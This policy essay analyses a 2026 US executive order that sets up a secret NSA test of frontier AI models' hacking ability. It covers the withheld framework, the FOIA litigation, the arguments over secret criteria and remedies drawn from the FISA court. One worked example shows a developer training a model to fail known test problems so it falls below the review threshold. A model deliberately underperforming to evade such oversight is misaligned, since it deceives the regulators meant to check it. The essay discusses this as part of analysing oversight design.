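Ninety days' notice of a new threshold doesn't help a developer who isn't allowed to read it. The US government keeps secret the threshold for its main review of frontier models, along with the tests behind it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up this review. The order is public, so readers can work out fairly precisely what the government has hidden and whether it had a good reason.

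### How the classified process works

The order is about models with "advanced cyber capabilities", such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Its text in the Federal Register gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process:

1. Three bodies build a classified "benchmarking process" to test how good models are at hacking. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
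2. They work out the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. None of them has a veto.
4. Officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The third step is ambiguous because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has reached it. Most commentators assume the second, and the NSA director probably does both.

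Alongside the tests, the order creates a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, but most press reports count from the public release, so a company that relied on them could get its launch schedule wrong by weeks.

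The NSA must build its tests whether or not developers agree, and it can run them on any model it can buy or download. But the order gives it no power to demand an unreleased model, and it rules out reading the section as authorizing compulsory licensing. Breaking Defense (2026) was therefore only half right to report that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part.

The order guarantees developers very little in return. It does not require the NSA to tell a company its model's score, the threshold or the reasons for a designation, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

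### Since the August deadline

The White House finished its AI framework by the deadline but declined to describe it. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework, and many observers expected to read the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials went through the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

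The public knows about the framework's contents only from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

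If this account is right, the order and the framework now use different definitions. The order's depends on a hacking test, while the framework's also depends on how the developer releases the model. An open model could far exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the review.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September, according to its account in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling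 60 pages, and would release none of them.

It did have to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
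| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may use a covered model early, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; companies' confidential information |

The earliest message on the list is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently clearing partners for a covered model before they had finished the rules for doing so.

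The national security ground is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption protects only classified information. Perhaps someone classified the framework later, or it quotes the secret threshold. If it only quotes the threshold, officials could black out those lines. In its letter, the government claims that it can't reasonably separate out anything for release, which is hard to believe of all seven pages. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

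Meanwhile, the reviews went ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The public has only his word for this, because neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

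### The case for secrecy

There are three main reasons for keeping a test like this secret, and they justify hiding different things.

One is that developers can game a published test. In an ordinary exam the cheat wants a high score, but here a developer that wants to avoid review wants a low one. Suppose that the test has 100 hacking problems, that the threshold is 50, and that a model can solve 60 percent of problems of this kind. If the developer has seen 20 of them and trains the model to fail those, the model solves about 60 percent of the other 80:

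0.6 × 80 = 48

The model is now below the threshold but just as good at hacking as before. This is a strong reason to hide the problems but a weak one to hide the threshold, because a developer that knows the threshold and stays below it by actually making its model worse at hacking has achieved the rule's purpose.

Attackers could also learn from the details. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A test problem might contain a working attack on software that hospitals still use, and a detailed result might help criminals find flaws. Much of this danger, however, ends when someone fixes the flaw.

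The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the reviews give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with its own hacking as well as its defences. That is a plausible motive for secrecy, and it also gives the NSA a reason to keep some results quiet that is unrelated to whether the model is safe to release.

Finally, developers share more when they trust the tester to keep their information confidential. This matters especially in a voluntary scheme, since a company that fears leaks can decline to take part. But this is a reason to protect developers' secrets, not the threshold, which belongs to the government. The argument applies best to the trusted-partner messages, because the government says the names come from confidential customer lists.

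Together, the three reasons support hiding the test problems, some results and companies' private information. To justify hiding the criteria as well, the government would need to show that publishing them would reveal the rest. Sometimes it might, since a threshold worded as "can break into this model of power-station controller" would reveal that the controller can be broken into. A drafter can avoid that by naming the kind of system rather than the product.

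### The case against secret law

Publication is on Fuller's list because people can't follow a rule they can't read. They can't challenge it either, and outsiders can't tell whether officials applied it as written or approved a friendly company regardless. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that if officials judge a model unsafe, the public also can't tell whether the decision was sound or political.

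Critics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, says a safety rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both.

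One reply is that the framework is voluntary, not law, so nobody can break it and nobody needs to read it in order to obey. Protect Democracy overstates its case in claiming that the executive is "choosing which companies can release their products", since the order itself gives officials no such choice.

The reply is less convincing because officials have other means of pressure. In June, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by putting them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Developers therefore have reason to treat an invitation from the same government as almost a requirement. Customers may also come to prefer models that have been through the review.

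Secrecy also hides honest mistakes. Epoch AI keeps most of its FrontierMath problems private, but it announced the errors it found in them. If the NSA's test had as many errors, the agency might find and fix them, but a developer whose model it had wrongly designated would never learn that it had grounds to complain.

The government may instead have little to hide. The Semafor columnist suspects as much, and Nolan's source from the briefing thought that the key terms had no clear definition. Outsiders can't tell a secret standard from a missing one, and publishing the criteria would at least show them whether a standard exists.

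### A developer that can't tell

A hypothetical company has 60 employees and a closed model that finds flaws in its customers' software. It spends $4 million a month and wants to launch in six weeks. Do the rules cover its model?

The leaked definition doesn't make clear whether the model is covered. The model is closed-source, but it may be state-of-the-art at finding one type of flaw and mediocre at everything else. It arguably poses a national security risk, because any tool that finds flaws could help an attacker, but so do many ordinary security products. The company could also run a hundred tests of its own and still not know whether the results were above or below the NSA's threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned about this in June, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and noted that the public would get no chance to comment on the criteria.

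The order lets the company ask, but sets no deadline for an answer. If the answer is yes and the company volunteers for the full review, a month's delay costs it about $4 million, and its own engineers may lose access to the model while they wait. The order imposes no penalty for not asking, but the company then has to guess whether another official will use export controls.

Larger rivals are better placed. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft, although people familiar with the plans told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*) that those companies had seen no details before the August meeting. Either way, they attended that meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reasonably concludes that the secrecy favors established companies.

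The Ethical Tech Project, a nonprofit, published five questions in August for judging whatever the government released, "including nothing". On the public record, the company would get these answers:

| Question from the Ethical Tech Project (2026) | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A secret hacking threshold, and a leaked definition with two undefined terms |
| How long can review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days; the order doesn't say what follows |
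| Who decides on access, and how? | Officials and the developer choose partners together, by unknown criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order provides no appeal |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Nobody has promised anything |

None of the three arguments for secrecy justifies hiding the criterion from this company. Telling it "your model is covered if it can take over a well-defended test network in at least three of ten attempts" would not reveal any test problems, unpatched flaws or other developers' secrets. The company might then weaken the model to stay below the threshold, which would be fine. It might also try to make the model look weaker than it is, but the hidden test problems are meant to catch that.

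The argument against secret law entitles the company to know the criterion, its result and the reasons, but not the test problems. A company that could read the problems before launch could cheat as in the example above, so the test would protect nobody.

Two more defects appear if the company's circumstances change. A French company would have to hand its most valuable product to a foreign intelligence agency to find out how the rules applied to it, and Ropes & Gray expects some governments to object. If the company published the model's weights for anyone to download, the leaked framework would not apply at all, even though a dangerous model is hardest to recall once people have copies. The exclusion may reflect the administration's support for open models, but it still rewards the riskier kind of release.

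### What officials can withhold

"Secret rule" covers several different things, and a government can make a separate choice about each.

| What officials might withhold | Under Order 14409 | When withholding makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| That the rule exists | Public | Almost never, if companies are meant to follow it |
| The criteria | Threshold classified, framework withheld | Only for details that would expose a particular weakness |
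| The test problems | Classified | While the test is in use or the flaws in it remain open |
| The results | For developers "as appropriate"; no duty to publish | Until someone fixes the flaws; longer for trade secrets |
| The reasons | No duty to give any | Where they would reveal a test problem |

Even what the first row describes can change. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test their new models before release. Within a week, the page was gone, and Reuters could not get an explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The agreements may have continued unchanged, but anyone who looked for the details after that would not have found them on the department's site.

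In practice, governments also sometimes publish results without the reasons for them. On 3 December, after meeting the companies that signed the White House Accord, the administration repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". As CNA reports it, the assessment came without evidence. That may be enough for a citizen wondering whether to trust her bank's website, but the bank's engineers need to know which encryption methods the government looked at and what period "immediate" covers.

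The legal basis for the review deserves its own row because none of the arguments for secrecy applies to it. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the government's authority for the review, officials pointed to the draft order from May and withheld it as legal advice. It is normal to protect lawyers' drafts, but an official could write a one-page statement of the legal authority without releasing any draft, and the statement would not help hackers. It might contain little of interest now, since a president hardly needs a statute to invite companies to cooperate, but it would become important if officials ever went beyond an invitation.

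### Five partial remedies

**Public criteria with secret test problems** would help the 60-person company most. The NSA would publish the skills it tests and the passing mark but not the current problems. Homeland Security News Wire argues for a version of this in which definitions and criteria are public and only information an attacker could use is restricted. However, outsiders can't tell whether the hidden problems match the published description. A test advertised as using "well-defended networks" might consist mostly of badly defended ones.

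Security-cleared reviewers can check that. They would read the problems, rerun a sample and compare the results with the published criteria. They also need the power to order a new test and a duty to publish as much of their findings as they safely can, because finding an error is of little use if they can't tell anyone. The order doesn't provide for such reviewers. Hickok points out that it also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office and requires no unclassified summary for Congress, so ordinary legislative oversight starts with very little information.

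Officials could publish **unclassified summaries** twice a year with little effort, reporting how many models they tested, how many they designated, how long the reviews took and how often a developer disputed the outcome. There are so few frontier developers that readers would guess some of the names, but that seems a minor drawback when Altman has already volunteered OpenAI's. The summaries would be useful to citizens and planners, but a company would learn nothing from them about its own model.

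**Delayed publication** works best when a specific event triggers it. Officials could release a test problem when they retire it and a result when the flaw behind it has a patch, with a final deadline so that they can't delay indefinitely. Researchers could then look for errors in old tests, but the information would come too late to help a company that launches in six weeks.

**Justified redactions** let a government publish a document with parts blacked out and a reason beside each gap. California's SB 53 has a similar rule for developers. The index in the Protect Democracy case also gives reasons, but for whole documents, and those are harder to test and dispute than a reason attached to a single line. Disputes also have to be judged by someone other than the person who made the redaction. In information cases, a federal judge can read the withheld pages in private, which is slow but independent.

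A government could adopt all five measures for about the cost of a few more staff. If it adopts only one, it should publish the criteria, because the other four mostly check or explain those criteria, which developers need to see first.

### What happened when a secret court began to publish

The United States has tried some of these remedies on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which is at least as secretive as the NSA's testing programme. The court, which Congress created in 1978, approves surveillance for national security, and usually only the government's lawyers appear before it.

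In 2006 the court began approving orders that made phone companies hand over records of Americans' calls in bulk. The statute allowed the government to collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the court accepted that this could mean nearly all of them. The public could read the statute but could not find out how the court interpreted it until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order in June 2013. That August, the court issued its first full opinion explaining why the programme was legal. In May 2015 a federal appeals court, after hearing both sides in public, held that the statute had never authorised the programme, which had by then run for nine years.

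Congress responded in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. The director of national intelligence now has to review each of the court's opinions that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as practicable. If national security prevents publication, the attorney general must at least summarise the interpretation in an unclassified statement. The court also has to appoint an outside expert, normally one with a security clearance, to argue in cases that raise new or significant questions, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate.

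The published opinions have disclosed new facts, many of them embarrassing to the government. An October 2018 opinion found that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages broke the law, after outside experts had argued against them. Another, from April 2022, described improper searches, including one for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The opinions were published without revealing sources or targets. Members of both parties cited the published abuses before Congress renewed the surveillance power in April 2024 with new limits on FBI searches.

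It is harder to show that publication changed the FBI's behaviour. By the government's count, the bureau's searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 120,000 the year after. That was before the 2022 opinion became public, so private pressure from the court and the FBI's own reforms probably caused much of the drop. Publication did give legislators evidence and let outsiders check the court's reasoning.

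The remedy had two serious weaknesses, the first of which was that it was slow. The 2018 opinion took almost a year and the 2022 one about 13 months. In 2024 Congress limited each review to 180 days. Even that would be too long for a model's test results, because most customers might have replaced the model by the time the public read them, but a ruling on what "state-of-the-art" means would stay useful for much longer.

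The other weakness is that the executive decides what to black out, and it can black out the main point. In 2022 the court ruled that a certain company didn't have to assist with surveillance because it didn't fit the statute's definition of a communications provider, and an appeals panel agreed the next year. The published versions hid what kind of company it was. Congress then widened the definition to cover such companies, so citizens had to debate a new power without official confirmation of whom it was for. (Press reports pointed to data centres.)

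A similar duty for Order 14409 would first have to require written reasons, because the court writes opinions but nothing obliges the NSA director to write down why a model is covered. Congress could require the director to write a short decision for each designation and give the developer a copy at once. It could also have a reviewer with a security clearance from outside the NSA decide within 30 days what to remove from the public version.
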